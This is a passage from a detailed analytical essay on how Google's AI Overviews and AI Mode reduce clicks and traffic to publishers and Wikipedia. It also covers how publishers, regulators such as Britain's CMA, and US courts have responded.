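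But many people in this group removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. Those who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with AI answers, and may have clicked less than the people who left would have. They still rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale than ordinary Google users did. People who choose AI Mode for a suitable question may also behave differently from people who have to use it for everything.

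### The effect on all searches

The 39.8% fall applies only to searches with an overview. If 41% of searches trigger an overview, as in the June version, overviews reduce total clicks by about 16%. Out of 1,000 searches, the 410 with overviews produce about 152 clicks, at 0.37 each. The other 590 produce about 372, at the April figure of 0.63 each, for a total of about 523. Without overviews, the 410 searches would produce 254 clicks, and the total would be 626.

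| Share of searches with an overview | Clicks per 1,000 searches | Clicks without overviews | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 583 | 628 | 7% |
| 41% | 523 | 626 | 16% |
| 60% | 474 | 624 | 24% |
| 100% | 370 | 620 | 40% |

The 18% comes from a Pew Research Center study of browsing in March 2025, which Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. With the slightly smaller effect in the April draft, clicks still fall by about 16% at the coverage reported in that draft, and by 22% at 60% coverage.

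The April draft also allows two direct checks. Across all searches, people averaged 0.52 clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 without, a fall of 19%. This includes the chance difference on searches that had no overview. The 7.5 clicks lost per person in two weeks were about 13% of the total. This figure is lower because it leaves out that chance difference, and because the people who saw overviews made about five more searches each, which made up for some of the lost clicks. A fall of about a sixth is a reasonable middle estimate.

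The forecasts for higher coverage assume that each new overview reduces clicks as much as current ones do. The actual loss could be smaller if Google adds overviews mainly to shopping searches, or larger if the summaries become more complete.

The experiment also left out phones, where an overview can fill most of the screen. It compared today's results page with the same page without the overview. If Google had never introduced overviews, it might have shown a featured snippet for some of these searches, which would also have answered the question and reduced clicks to publishers.

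### Wikipedia in three languages

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares the English and German versions of 499,927 Wikipedia articles, using Wikipedia's public counts of visits from search engines. The comparison relies on the timing of the launch. Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but didn't begin doing so in the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while German Wikipedia's readers are mostly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

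| Average monthly search visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English version | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German version | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Visits to both the English and German articles fell, so overviews can't explain the whole English decline. If the English articles had followed the German trend, they would have averaged about 3,764 visits a month. They actually averaged 5.45% fewer, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute this difference to overviews. A similar comparison with French articles gave a difference of 4.82%. The two estimates imply that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

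This reasoning assumes that, without overviews, English and German traffic would have kept changing at the same rate. The researchers found no clear sign of a gap opening before May, and when they reran the analysis as if overviews had launched in March, they found no significant effect. But the data cover only 13 months, so they can't show whether English and German traffic normally move apart in summer or autumn.

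The researchers also tested how much the trends could diverge for other reasons before the result became doubtful. The result held if divergences after the launch were no more than 40% of the largest one before it for German, or 35% for French, so a disturbance as large as that earlier one could make the result inconclusive. A comparison with Japanese articles also found a loss, but its estimate of 16.5% shows how much the size depends on the language chosen. The researchers give this estimate less weight because Japanese Wikipedia has a very different audience and they could use only the months before Google launched overviews in Japan that August.

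The 5% loss is an average over all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries without overviews and from searches that didn't trigger one, so it isn't directly comparable to the 39.8% in the experiment. If all of the loss came from Americans, who make up 40% of the audience, their visits fell by about 13%. The true American figure is probably lower, because some other English-speaking countries got overviews during 2024, but it is still much closer to the 16% estimate for all searches than to 39.8%.

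The effect may also differ between websites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that found Reddit communities had more comments and commenters after exposure to overviews. Overviews often link to Reddit, which doesn't usually rank near the top of ordinary results, so Reddit has fewer clicks to lose and more to gain.

Google disputes using referral counts to measure the effect on Wikipedia, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). The counts do include other search engines, but Google has about 90% of the market. They also leave out readers who would have arrived from a search and then clicked through to more articles, so Wikipedia's total loss could be larger.

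### Pew's browsing data

The Pew study observed people without changing what they saw on the page. Chapekis and colleagues followed 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025.

| What people did next | Page with an overview | Page without an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

When a page had an AI summary, people clicked a source cited in it on only 1% of visits. Someone who ended a session may have found the answer or given up, and the browsing records don't show which.

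Google called the Pew study's method flawed and its set of searches skewed, PPC Land reports. The study's timing is a weakness, because the researchers saved the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and Google's results could have changed by then. If someone had clicked on a page that later dropped out of the results, the researchers counted this as leaving for an unrelated site. This may partly explain why the study's click rates are so much lower than those in the experiment.

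People might also click less on the kinds of searches that produce overviews even if no overview appeared. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of the query and for each person's habits, and the gap remained, though it was smaller for longer queries. They still say their data can't show cause and effect.

The later experiment suggests that this problem may not be serious. People who used Google as usual averaged 0.37 clicks per search with an overview and 0.63 per search without one. The difference, 41%, is close to the 39.8% reduction the experiment measured by hiding overviews. A simple comparison would have been nearly right in that sample, because searches that normally show an overview got about as many clicks as other searches when the overview was hidden.

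Marketing companies have also made before-and-after comparisons, which are harder to interpret. PPC Land describes one by Seer Interactive, which found that on searches with overviews, the organic click rate fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025, and the rate for paid advertisements fell by 68%. The experiment found that overviews had no effect on advertising clicks, so something else was probably reducing both rates at Seer's clients.

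### What publishers report

Publishers' own figures often show losses much larger than a sixth. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found that Google sent 40% fewer visits to hundreds of publishers in July 2026 than in July 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). This decline was twice as steep as the previous year's. Ziff Davis, a large American digital publisher, said its organic visits from Google had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

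Other reported declines vary more widely. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of members of Digital Content Next, an American trade body, in which Google referrals over eight weeks in mid-2025 fell by a median of 10% from a year earlier. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the British competition regulator that its click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is the largest fall in clicks per appearance of a link, so it doesn't mean that the company lost 89% of its visitors.

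A co-founder of Axios, an American news site, made the broadest claim, writing in July 2026 that Google had "basically stopped sending people to websites", including Axios (VandeHei, 2026, *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*).

AI Overviews alone probably can't explain a fall of 40% in one year. Google was already showing them in July 2025, so only the growth since then counts. If their share of searches rose from Pew's 18% to the experiment's 41%, clicks per 1,000 searches would fall from 583 to 523, a drop of about 10%. Even if overviews had spread to every search, clicks would fall to 370, a drop of about 37%. These figures come from different groups of people, and the effect of overviews may have grown since early 2026, but 10% is far below 40%. AI Mode has probably added to the losses.

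Publishers' traffic totals also reflect changes in ranking. When Google changes its formula, some sites rise and others fall, whether or not an overview appears. Publishers that lose visits have more reason to announce it than those that gain them.

Demand for the publishers' work has also changed. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that after May 2024, news sites lost direct visitors as well as visitors from search. People who type in a newspaper's address don't see an overview first. Fewer discoveries through search may eventually mean fewer regular readers, but direct visits had already been falling. Google also made a major change to its ranking in August 2024, three months after launching overviews, so a simple comparison of 2023 with 2025 includes the effects of both.

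Some people also take their questions to chatbots. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still used Google, while other research found that people were searching and clicking less (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*). A person can use Google every day and still ask ChatGPT some of the questions that used to lead to a publisher's site.

Several moderate losses can add up to a large one. Suppose a publisher gets 100,000 visits a month from Google. Searches for its subjects fall by 10%, which leaves 90,000 visits. A ranking change cuts those by 15%, to 76,500, and overviews cut the remainder by 16%, to about 64,300. The publisher has lost 36% of its Google traffic, close to Ziff Davis's figure, but overviews account for less than half of the loss. Ziff Davis's own mix of causes may be quite different, and we can't work it out from the total alone.

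### Google's defence

Google's fullest reply came from its head of search in August 2025. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year". She also said that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", after which people don't quickly click back, than a year before.

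In Reid's account, people were searching more, asking longer questions and seeing more links. People asking when the next full moon is might not need to click, but others would read further. Traffic was also moving to forums, videos and podcasts, so some sites lost visitors while others gained them. Reid said that reports of dramatic overall declines often relied on faulty methods, isolated examples or changes that happened before Google introduced its AI features.

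The claim about total clicks could be true even if overviews reduce clicks per search. If overviews appeared on 18% of searches, as Pew found, they would have cut clicks by about 7%, and an 8% rise in searches would have kept the total stable. If they appeared on 41%, searches would have to rise by about 20%. But if searches were growing for other reasons, stable clicks would still be a loss for publishers, because the total would have risen without overviews.

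Google hasn't published the figures needed to check Reid's statement. Nobody outside the company can check its more recent total of billions of weekly clicks from AI features either, as Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*. Reid's statement also predates most of the year in which Chartbeat recorded a 40% fall.

Some publishers may have lost much more than others partly because traffic moved between sites. That movement can't explain the experiment's result, because the experiment counted clicks to every outside website, including forums.

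The claim about quality is easier to test. According to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid later said that overviews mostly removed "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page, sees a fact and immediately goes back. If so, the extra visits in the group without overviews should have been noticeably shorter.

In both groups, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without the person doing anything on the page, Search Engine Journal reports. About four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the search results, and people in both groups spent a similar amount of time on the sites.

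Every 1,000 searches led to 370 visits with an overview and 620 without one. About 67 of the 370 visits, or 18%, were short. If the 250 lost visits had all been short, 317 of the 620 visits without overviews, or 51%, would have been short. The actual share was still about 18%, which implies that roughly 205 of the lost visits were not short. Reid's example of a bounce lasted half a second, so such visits should fall well within the ten-second limit.

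Google may be using a different measure. Sen told Seufert that the experiment couldn't measure whether people went on to buy anything, and had too few clicks from within overviews to study them separately. Average quality could also have risen over the year for other reasons, such as better ranking. But on the available measures, overviews removed useful visits as well as brief ones.

### Gains for one site, losses for all

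Some of the first click-through rates that site owners shared from Google's new report were worse than in ordinary search, some were about the same and some were better (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*). Even a good rate doesn't measure how many clicks the summaries prevented.

One site tried to measure how Google's AI features affected its traffic by opting out of them. It estimated that the features had been sending it 21% of its clicks, though its ordinary listings may have gained some visits after it opted out (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*).

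This is consistent with Agarwal and Sen's results. The experiment removed the whole overview, including everyone's links in it. When a single site opts out, Google can still show an overview above that site's ordinary listing, with links only to other sites. The chess club could therefore lose visitors because overviews exist and lose still more by opting out. Similarly, German newspapers could lose readers to competitors when only their own extracts became shorter.

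## How publishers and creators respond to lost traffic

A chess club that loses visitors to AI Overviews may attract fewer members, but its volunteers can keep the website going. A site that pays its writers needs the income from visits. Many publishers fear that AI summaries will leave them too little money to produce the pages the summaries draw on. That outcome depends on a chain of three steps, and the evidence gets weaker at each one.

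| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Summaries reduce visits | Strong, from a randomized experiment on desktop computers |
| Fewer visits reduce income | Moderate, from the way sites earn money and from individual cases |
| Less income leads to less new work | Weak, from a few closures and from hiring data that mostly predate AI Overviews |

Xu and colleagues found that at least 50.6% of the pages cited in overviews carry display ads, so a lost visit to one of them usually means lost ad income. Google still shows its own ads on results pages with overviews, sometimes above the overview.

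### Two sites with the same loss

Suppose two chess sites each find 70% of their audience through Google. The first gets 200,000 visits a month, averaging 1.5 pages each, and advertisers pay $15 per thousand page views, so it earns $4,500 a month. The second has 600 subscribers who each pay $10 a month. Every month 5% of them cancel and 30 people join, 21 of whom found the site through Google.

The table shows their monthly income if visits from Google fall by 16%, roughly the effect of overviews across all searches, or by 40%, the effect on searches that show an overview.

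| | Advertising site | Subscription site |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $4,500 | $6,000 |
| 16% fall, first month | $3,996 | $5,966 |
| 16% fall, after a year | $3,996 | $5,691 |
| 16% fall, eventually | $3,996 | $5,328 |
| 40% fall, first month | $3,240 | $5,916 |
| 40% fall, after a year | $3,240 | $5,228 |
| 40% fall, eventually | $3,240 | $4,320 |

The advertising site immediately loses 11% or 28% of its income. If it spends $500 a month on hosting and $200 on each article, it can afford 17 new articles a month after the smaller loss or 13 after the larger one, down from 20. The hosting bill stays the same, so the whole loss comes out of the writing budget.

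The subscription site eventually loses the same percentages, but less than half of that in the first year. Its existing subscribers keep paying, and the losses come from potential subscribers who never find the site. The owner could easily mistake the slow decline for a problem with the writing or the price.

These figures are right only if visitors lost to overviews would have subscribed as often as other visitors. Someone who wanted only one rule of chess was probably less likely to pay, in which case the subscription site would lose less than the figures suggest. The experiment on overviews couldn't measure purchases, so it can't show whether these visitors would have subscribed less often.

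Abu-Fadel reports that some publishers are putting more effort into subscriptions, newsletters and social platforms. Readers who come back without searching protect a site from changes at Google. But a newsletter needs new readers to replace those who leave, and many new readers used to arrive through search.

### Stereogum and The Planet D

Xu and colleagues cite two smaller publishers that reported much heavier losses than either chess site. The music site Stereogum blamed overviews for a 70% drop in its advertising revenue. The travel blog The Planet D lost 90% of its traffic after overviews were introduced, and then closed.

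The owners of The Planet D stopped publishing the blog, so the last step can happen. But a 90% drop is far more than the average effect of an overview. In the experiment, even the first ordinary result lost only about half its clicks when an overview appeared above it. The blog may have depended on searches that were unusually vulnerable to overviews, or a change in Google's ranking may have hurt it at the same time. Both cases rest largely on the publishers' own explanations.

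### When newspapers blocked AI crawlers

Many publishers reacted to chatbots by trying to keep AI companies off their sites. A website can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, although a crawler can ignore the list. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* followed 30 large news sites, including those of CNN, the *New York Times* and ESPN. From mid-2023 onwards, 24 of them blocked at least one AI crawler, usually starting with OpenAI's.

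The sites started blocking at different times, so the researchers could compare each one with sites that hadn't yet blocked a crawler or never did. They used three sources of traffic data and looked at the first six weeks after blocking. The percentages below are converted from the study's logarithms.

| Source of data | Change in weekly visits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
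| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

Part of such a fall could be the loss of the blocked crawlers' own visits. Comscore's data excludes those visits because it records the browsing of American households. Comscore's estimate is close to the other two, but it is the least certain of the three, and only SimilarWeb's range excludes zero.

The researchers checked that traffic at these sites had followed the same trend as at the others before blocking. Of the 24 sites, 19 changed nothing else in their robots.txt files at the time. The researchers also assigned the sites random false blocking dates 50 times, and none of those runs produced as large a fall in traffic.

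Their explanation is harder to accept. They suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But companies take months to train a model, and the fall came within six weeks, when AI services still sent news sites few visitors. The fall may be real but have another cause. It also became statistically indistinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks, and smaller news sites showed no clear effect.

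These newspapers still let in Google's search crawler, and the main analysis ends in May 2024, when overviews began, so the study can't show what happens to a site that withdraws from overviews. But it gives publishers a reason to doubt that blocking will bring readers back. Some of the sites removed their blocks in 2024. Others may have accepted a temporary loss, hoping to sell a licence later.

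### Changes to pages and hiring

The same study compared the newspapers' pages with those of 100 large retail sites before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Relative to the retailers, the news sites' pages gained 68% more interactive elements, such as buttons and form fields, and 50% more advertising and tracking code. Elements that mark articles and sections fell by 31%, though the evidence is weaker. Images and video grew 41% faster than at the retailers, but the difference could be due to chance.

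The researchers conclude that newspapers moved towards richer material that a language model can't easily copy. But a new button on a page could belong to a cookie notice or a subscription form as easily as to an interactive map, and the advertising code suggests a simpler motive, which is to earn more from each remaining visitor. It is clearer that newspapers didn't respond to cheap AI writing by publishing more text.

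Publishers didn't cut hiring of journalists more than hiring for other jobs either. Advertisements for both kinds of job were declining, but those for editorial jobs declined more slowly. After November 2022, each publisher advertised on average 7.6 more editorial jobs a month, relative to its other jobs, than before. Job advertisements don't show redundancies. The result is evidence against newspapers having quickly replaced reporters with software, but it comes too early to show how a large fall in search traffic affects a newsroom.

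### Question sites, Wikipedia and Reddit

Lost traffic could reduce contributions from volunteers, who write much of the material that AI summaries use. Advertising income doesn't directly affect them, but Wikipedia's editors come from its readers, and a question site needs people to post questions before anyone can answer them.

*The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, visits and new questions fell at Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, especially on subjects that ChatGPT handled well. Reddit's communities for programmers showed no such decline. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) found that among new and popular Wikipedia articles, those that resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more views and edits after the release than those that didn't.

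AI Overviews increased comments on Reddit, which fits this pattern because many people go there for other people's opinions and conversation. A chess player who wants to know whether a king in check can castle needs only one correct sentence, but a player who wants to discuss whether a difficult opening is worth learning needs other players.

Stack Overflow's readers lose nothing when programmers stop posting questions that others have already answered. But when someone solves a new problem in a private conversation with a chatbot, the next person can't find the solution, and no future model can learn from a public copy of it. The number of questions posted doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a fall in that number isn't always a loss.

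### What readers gain and lose

Google argues that AI features serve readers well. Its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, published in June 2026, reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over a billion for AI Mode, and said that people were more satisfied and searched more often. The number of overview users doesn't show that people prefer overviews, since Google displays them without asking. The experiment found no measurable gain in satisfaction and no clear increase in searching.

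Still, the chess learner who gets the rule without first closing a video advertisement is slightly better off. Readers shouldn't have to visit pages they don't need just to support publishers.

In the long run, how much readers lose depends on which sites stop publishing. Thousands of pages explain castling in chess, so few learners would notice if half of them disappeared. If a town's only newspaper closed, residents would lose reporting that nobody else does, and AI summaries could no longer draw on it. Advertisers pay about the same for a visit to either kind of page, so a page that is harder to replace is no better protected when traffic falls.

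### Why one site has little bargaining power

A publisher who objects to AI summaries could withhold its content from them until Google offers better terms. Suppose 1,000 people ask Google whether a king in check can castle. At the click rates in the experiment, the top-ranked page gets about 120 visits from its ordinary link with an overview at the top, and 230 without one. The links inside the overview together bring about 30 more visits.

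Suppose eight sites share those 30 visits equally. One is the chess club, which ranks first. Another is a homework site that ranks tenth and gets ten visits from its ordinary link in either case.

| Sites that let Google use their pages | Visits to chess club | Visits to homework site |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 124 | 14 |
| All except the chess club | 120 | 14 |
| Only the homework site | 120 | 40 |
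| None, so there is no overview | 230 | 10 |

If the club withdraws alone, it loses four visits and Google writes the overview from the other seven sites. The club would gain over 100 visits if every site withdrew. But the homework site gets the most visits when it is the only one left, so it has no reason to join a boycott. Google needs only one site with a correct explanation to stay, and for common knowledge it has thousands. The model may also be able to explain the rule from its training, without using any site.

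A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a better position, because for a few hours no other site can supply the facts. Once competitors have rewritten the story, Google can use their versions.

Publishers met the same problem with Google News. German newspapers soon gave in to Google. Spain's compulsory fee stopped publishers from undercutting each other, but Google closed the service in Spain. Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that letting publishers leave AI Overviews one at a time will therefore do little to reverse the damage. She adds that Google has a power over publishers that other AI companies lack, because publishers need to stay in its search index.

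### Google's controls in 2026

For the first two years of AI Overviews, a site couldn't leave them without also losing something in ordinary search. Google collects pages for both with the same crawler, so a site that blocked it would lose its ordinary listings. A site could use Google's snippet controls to keep its text out of overviews, but it would also lose the extract under its ordinary link. A separate control, Google-Extended, lets sites keep their pages out of training for Google's Gemini models and out of its AI products outside Search, but it doesn't remove them from overviews.

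In June 2026 Google began testing a switch in Search Console that lets site owners opt out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, its feed of suggested articles. A site that opts out gets no links or visits from these features, and Google says it won't use the choice as a signal for ranking ordinary results. According to PPC Land, Google includes every site by default, and the switch applies to the whole property. Google started with some site owners in Britain, and Herdl, a marketing agency, reports that owners in other countries, including the United States, have since seen the switch.

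| Control | What a site can withhold | What it gives up or leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Block Google's search crawler | Pages for both search and AI summaries | Ordinary listings |
| Limit snippets | Text for overviews | Some or all of the extract under its ordinary link |
| Google-Extended | Pages for Gemini training and for AI products outside Search | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Search Console switch | Pages for AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover | Links and visits from those features |

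The switch removes the biggest drawback of leaving, which was losing a place in ordinary search. It doesn't change the second row of the chess club's table, because the other seven sites can still supply the answer.

### The British requirement

Google introduced the switch while the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, was preparing to require one. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision published on 3 June, applies to everyone who puts material on the web, including individual creators.

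Google must let publishers withhold their pages from model training, from fine-tuning (training an existing model further on selected material), and from grounding, in which a model draws on retrieved pages to write an answer. Google may not lower a site's ordinary ranking for refusing, or get around the refusal by paying another company to collect the pages. It must also credit sources clearly and tell publishers how often their pages appear in AI features and how often people click on them.

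The requirement doesn't make Google remove material that its models have already learned, and it lets Google use open-source datasets that contain withheld pages. Many publishers objected that the legality of some of these datasets is disputed. The CMA reasoned that Google's position in search gives it no special advantage in using such datasets, because anyone can use them.

Publishers also asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. A newspaper might accept links in an overview but refuse to supply AI Mode, which answers in text throughout. The CMA thought separate controls were unnecessary and would make the system too complicated, but it did require controls for single pages and sections of a site. The chess club could then leave its page on castling, which competes with thousands of others, in overviews and withhold its members' annotated games.

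Google opposed several parts of the plan. It argued that page-level controls would require it to crawl pages repeatedly and would give users an inconsistent service. The CMA had seen no evidence that the controls would require extra crawling, and pointed out that Google already offers page-level choices for other purposes. Google later confirmed that it could build the controls in nine months.

Google's objection about free-riding is stronger. If publishers could opt out of training without opting out of grounding, they could refuse to help build a model but still get visits from its answers. The CMA decided that its concerns about Google's other AI products didn't require letting publishers make that choice. Google also complained that the rules could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals", since a chatbot company without a search engine has to follow only the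 general law. That is true, but such a company also can't tell publishers that refusing to let it use their content will affect their ranking in Google's results.

Many publishers, including the BBC and the owner of the *Guardian*, preferred that Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. Publishers could then block the AI crawler themselves and see what it fetched. The CMA accepted that this could work about as well as the controls, but judged the controls more proportionate. Google had said that separate crawlers would be very costly. The CMA also noted that even then it would have to check what Google did with the pages internally, since Google could pass them between systems.

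The rules don't require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects the controls to strengthen publishers' negotiating position, but several respondents to its consultation said sites can't realistically opt out of AI Overviews while readers rely on them. The PPA, which represents British magazine publishers, welcomed the page-level controls but said the CMA had left out some of the association's main recommendations. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) criticised the wider set of proposals for not addressing the causes of Google's market power.

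The main rules were due to take effect on 3 December 2026, and the page-level controls are due in March 2027. The CMA plans to watch how many publishers use the controls, how their traffic changes, and whether Google signs more deals with them. If necessary, it will bring forward work on what it calls "a fair exchange of value". That could include payment terms, which some publishers had asked it to speed up.

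### Licences and payment tests

Google already pays some publishers for AI uses of their work. About 400 take part in its News AI licensing pilot, including the *Washington Post*, CNN and the *Financial Times*. Axios also takes part, although its co-founder has complained about lost traffic. Abu-Fadel describes reports that Google is separately testing payments for material used in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the terms are not public.

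The advertising site from the earlier example earns 2.25 cents per visit. For every 1,000 searches with an overview at the top of the page, the first result loses about 110 visits, so Google would have to pay that site roughly $2.50 to replace the lost income. At the same rate, the 250 visits lost across all sites would be worth about $5.60. A publisher that earns less from advertising would need less, and one that turns visitors into subscribers might need much more.

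A payment that replaces lost income could be more or less than the material is worth to Google. If the owner of a page on castling asked for even $2.50, Google could turn to another site. The best-known participants in the pilot are large news organisations, whose new reporting each day Google can't easily find elsewhere. Individual creators who explain well-known subjects have much less bargaining power, even if overviews use their pages just as often.

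### Publishers in the American courts

American publishers have so far failed to use competition law to get what Google wouldn't offer them. Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled against Google's search monopoly, issued his remedies decision on 2 September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case" (Fortune, 2025).

Mehta also declined to order Google to let publishers keep their material out of its AI products. In the reasons Radsch quotes, the court had heard about Google's existing controls but had no testimony "from a single publisher". Mehta didn't doubt that publishers faced new difficulties, but wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". The experiment on AI Overviews took place a few months after the ruling, so he couldn't consider it.

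Better evidence of lost clicks might not have helped in the private lawsuits, which failed mainly on legal grounds. Helena World Chronicle of Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi sued Google on behalf of American news publishers. Mehta dismissed their case on 20 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers’ ‘Monopoly Broth’ Antitrust Claims* (2026) explains that the two companies hadn't shown they took part in the market they accused Google of restraining, and had sued too late.

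The newspapers also argued that Google was tying two products together, meaning that anyone who wanted one had to accept the other. Tobitt (2026), in *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers*, reports that Mehta found no tying arrangement because Search and AI Overviews were not separate products. Google made a similar argument to the CMA, saying that Search is one integrated product. Under UK law, however, the CMA still required a way for publishers to opt out of the AI features while staying in the rest of Search.

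Chegg, which sells homework help online, and Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone*, *Billboard* and *Variety*, separately sued Google. Both argued that Google used its power in search to get material for its AI products without paying. Penske relied on competition law instead of copyright after two federal judges ruled for AI companies over their use of books, according to CJR, a magazine about journalism.

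Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026. According to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026), he reasoned that the claims rested on an "expectation", not an agreement with Google. Websites had let Google copy their pages for years because it sent them visitors, but Google had never promised to keep sending them. *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026) describes a gap between concerns about Google's power and what federal law covers. The ruling therefore doesn't mean that overviews are harmless to publishers.

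### Investigations in Europe and Brazil

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google used publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or letting them refuse. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) explains that the case also covers YouTube videos, and that the Commission is examining whether Google's access to this material puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

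These two concerns could call for different remedies. Requiring Google to pay would give publishers income, but its rivals would still lack the material. Giving rivals the same access as Google could help them compete, but publishers might then lose visits to several AI services instead of one. The Commission has no legal deadline for a decision. Google's new switch may weaken the complaint that publishers can't refuse.

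The Commission has also ruled against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a European law on large online services, for favouring its own services in search results. The European Publishers Council says Google has proposed applying the principles of that decision to AI Overviews and AI Mode. Fair treatment in the choice of links would help publishers whom Google had passed over for its own services, such as YouTube, but it wouldn't bring back readers who are satisfied with the AI summary.

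Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has opened an investigation into Google over payment to publishers, and India's is also examining how Google's AI search affects them. Radsch argues that these regulators now have the evidence that Mehta lacked. The experiment measured a loss of clicks, but only among American desktop users. The regulators would still need to establish how much income publishers in their own countries have lost, and whether Google broke the law in causing that loss.

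## How far the directory comparison holds for AI

Judges and regulators have to work from what AI summaries have done so far. Some writers look further ahead by comparing AI with the search engines that replaced web directories. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Editors chose and described websites by hand, which cost a lot per site.
2. Software chose pages far more cheaply, and readers moved to it.
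3. AI can now choose sources, and explain what they contain, far more cheaply than people can.
4. Readers will therefore move to AI, which will displace human curators and perhaps publishers too.

The first two premises are only about choosing pages, so extending the argument to publishers requires a separate reason. The argument also holds only if whatever decided the contest between directories and algorithmic ranking around 2000 still applies today.

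### Writers who make the comparison

NextDraft's *The Missing Link*, a newsletter piece from May 2026, recalls how Google's links replaced Yahoo's directory and warns that AI could now replace the links. The Eclectic Light Company describes a similar sequence, from directories to ranked results to AI summaries.

The comparison is strongest on readers' effort. A directory led the chess learner to a site in 1997, Google led them to a page in 2003, and an AI Overview gives them a sentence in 2026. A service that saves this much effort can win readers even if experts think the older one is better made. Sherman expected the Open Directory to thrive because of its quality, but readers left it.

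In December 2022, Gmail's creator, Paul Buchheit, predicted the latest step in search, in which AI gathers links through the old search engine and then summarises them, like a human researcher working almost instantly (Hearing, 2023, *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines*). Google launched AI Overviews, which work in much this way, 17 months later.

### Writers who draw a different lesson

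MacKenzie's *The Future of Search* (2025) gives the best reason to doubt that AI is simply the next step after directories and search engines, though it doesn't discuss directories. An older search engine, he writes, "took you outside of itself". Site owners could show advertisements to the visitors it sent, so they had a reason to write new pages and update old ones. A chatbot mostly keeps people inside the conversation. It saves readers effort, as search engines did, but often by making the visit to the site unnecessary. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan make a similar distinction between directing people to information and supplying it.

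*Will AI Destroy the World Wide Web?*, in Communications of the ACM, considers how this could affect AI. Developers train language models partly on public web pages, and fewer people will write those pages if nobody visits them. People may also fill the web with AI-written text. A 2024 paper in *Nature* found that training indiscriminately on such text causes lasting defects, because the model loses rarer material. Critics reply that developers can avoid this by adding AI-written text to human writing instead of replacing human writing with it. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so a shortage of fresh facts looks like a more pressing problem than a shortage of training text.

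Other writers think the history points towards a revival of directories. The History of the Web's *Can Directories Rise Again?* argues that spam ruined the early search engines, but Yahoo's editors could recognize it. The essay says AI-written junk is now making search worse again, so many small human-edited directories might succeed where one giant directory can't. It probably overstates how well Yahoo's directory worked, though. It says that at Yahoo's peak each editor added a thousand sites a day, or one every 29 seconds over eight hours. At that speed, ten editors could have listed 3.2 million sites, the directory's peak size, in 320 days, so it is hard to see why site owners faced such long delays.

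Evans's 2015 essay *Search, discovery and marketing* gives a better reason for lists to survive. A list can suggest things that people wouldn't have thought to look for, but on a large subject it becomes too long to use or leaves too much out. Search can cover everything, but people have to know what they want. At the time, typing "what should I read next?" into Google wasn't useful. Butler's *Unscalable, Hand-Crafted Lists of Links* (2024) similarly argues that the popular curators of the mid-2000s avoided Yahoo's fate because they never claimed to map the whole web.

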